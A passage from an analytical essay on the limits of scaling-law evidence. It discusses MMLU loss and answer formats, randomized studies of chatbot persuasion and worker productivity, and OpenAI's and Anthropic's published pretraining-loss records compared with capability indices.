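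The dataset also mattered at equal compute. At the largest budget, humanities loss was 12% worse than science loss for models trained on DCLM, but only 4% worse for those trained on Nemotron-CC.

Held and colleagues also tried several ways of asking the questions. Scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter, and 61% when the team listed the lettered options but scored the probability of the whole option text. Accuracy was almost the same either way (82.0% and 81.3% for the best model). Much of MMLU's apparent irregularity at small scale therefore comes from the answer format. This agrees with what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with cloze questions.

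The team then connected their results to other developers' models in two steps. They predicted loss on the test answers from compute, using only their own runs, and then predicted accuracy from that loss with a single curve. The second step also held when they checked it on OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. As in Ruan and colleagues' method, only the second step carries over between training recipes. But loss on the test answers is very closely related to the score, and training for the test improves both, so the agreement across developers' models is less surprising than it would be for loss on ordinary text.

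None of these experiments used as much compute as leading models. The last column of the table shows the low cluster-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, divided by the compute of each study's largest run.

| Study | Largest run | Compute (FLOP) | GPT-4.5 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | Largest budget | 10^20 | 1,200,000 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens | 7.6 × 10^21 | 16,000 |
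| Du and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | 250 |

Du's 32B model is comparable to Llama 2 70B in compute, but it is a single run. The evidence that the exponent stays constant as M changes comes from models trained with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 2 7B. An abrupt change in the exponent just beyond that range would be surprising, but Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation from small LSTMs shows how much a conclusion can depend on such an assumption. All these runs stop before post-training.

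### Random assignment of people to models

Some experiments control only part of the comparison between models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far people's political opinions moved, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and those who talked to a chatbot discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models.

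The design is useful for studying scaling because the team gave open base models of many sizes the same post-training to turn them into chatbots. It then compared these with models post-trained by their own developers. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. The increase was about 1.8 points for the models with identical post-training and about 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, for the developers' own versions.

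One reading is that differences in post-training outweigh the effect of scale when each company uses its own methods. In the study, two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by about 3.5 points, though they were presumably built on the same base model and would therefore sit at the same place on the compute axis. On the slope for all the models, a difference that large corresponds to more than a hundredfold increase in compute. The slope of 0.3 is imprecise, though, because it rests on a handful of models whose compute outsiders have to estimate, and random errors in those estimates flatten the fitted line.

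Equal post-training removes one confounder, so the slope of 1.8 is closer than the other two slopes to what a single developer would get from more compute. It still does not quite match, because the base models differ in their training data.

Merali's experiment, also from 2025, measured productivity. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with the help of one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Merali found that each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, and attributed 56% of this gain to more compute and 44% to better algorithms. The gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps.

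Random assignment deals with a real problem. If people chose their own models, the quickest professionals might choose the newest ones, and the models would get credit for their users. With chance deciding, a difference in average time between two groups is an effect of the model, apart from luck. But nobody assigned compute to the models. Write m for a model's true effect on working time, and

m = a + b · log C + r

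where r is everything about the model other than its compute. Randomizing people gives an unbiased estimate of m for each of the 13 models. It does nothing to stop r from rising or falling with C, so b has the same omitted-variable bias as a line through benchmark scores.

Recruiting more people wouldn't help much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 1 for log C across the models, 5% of working time for r, and 40% for individual professionals. With 38 people for each of the 13 models, or about 500 in total, the average for a model has a standard error of 40/√38, or 6.5%, and the slope has a standard error of √(5² + 6.5²)/√13, or about 2.3 points. Ten times as many people would reduce the slope's error to 1.5, and an infinite number would reduce it only to 1.4, because there would still be 13 models.

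This affects the split between compute and algorithms more than it affects the 8%. The yearly gain describes what happened to the models people could use. Compute's share of that gain depends on the slope b, and among 13 models released over a few years, the newer ones tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. If b is too steep by a factor of 1.3, the ratio of pooled to within-family slopes in Ho and colleagues' data, and compute's share is proportional to b, that share would fall from 56% to 43%, making algorithms the larger cause. The study is therefore strong evidence that newer models save more time, but rather weak evidence about how much of the gain came from compute and how much from algorithms.

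### One developer's successive models

A single company's successive models are not necessarily close to a controlled series, even though the same people trained them, the company knows the exact compute, and it can test every model in the same way. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models back to 2023 or earlier, so we can examine two such series.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety limits. The record plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the chart but wished for one that used training compute instead of date.

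Without compute, the record can't give a slope in compute. With compute, it still wouldn't give the slope for a fixed recipe. The change in loss between two successive models is

change = (effect of more compute) + (effect of a new recipe)

and a developer that releases a new model has usually changed both. Every additional model adds one equation and one more unknown recipe.

The trend in loss over time makes a fixed recipe implausible. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A power law in compute flattens out, so a fixed recipe with steadily growing compute should have produced a slowdown. Either compute grew far faster than before, or the data and methods improved,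 or both, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some of the shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o, which would make the models before and after it hard to compare. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 couldn't explain an acceleration in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text is small.

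Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. The table shows how much loss misses as a result. Its figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

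| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but a much lower index. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimals, but the last is more than ten points ahead of the first on the index. Equal loss meant equal scores in Du's experiment because no training followed the main stage, whereas most of the difference between these models arose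 after that stage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, the capability index still rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other training data. So a good measure of the base model would still leave roughly half of these models' recent progress unexplained. It is unclear whether the same fraction holds for closed models.

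Loss also depends on choices that have little to do with ability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that a developer can change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of the main training stage, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss without a worse final model. If these choices changed between two models in a series, the recorded losses would show a jump or a stall that users of the finished models wouldn't notice.

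Anthropic has disclosed only an upper bound on training compute. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. Kaplan adds, in 机器之心's account, that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability, so much so that a model's total training compute is a much weaker indicator of its ability than its loss. Anthropic may be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, although it needs a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

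This bound casts doubt on some of the points on the plot, although it doesn't give any model's exact position. The informal estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is at least 13 times too high if that model is among the "most". Even the low cluster estimate for GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5.2 used less than 10^26 FLOP, it scored 179 on the capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, with less compute. A line from GPT-4.5 to Fable 5.2 would then slope downwards, like the line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-4.5 and Fable 5.2 were released about a year and a half apart, by different developers using different recipes.
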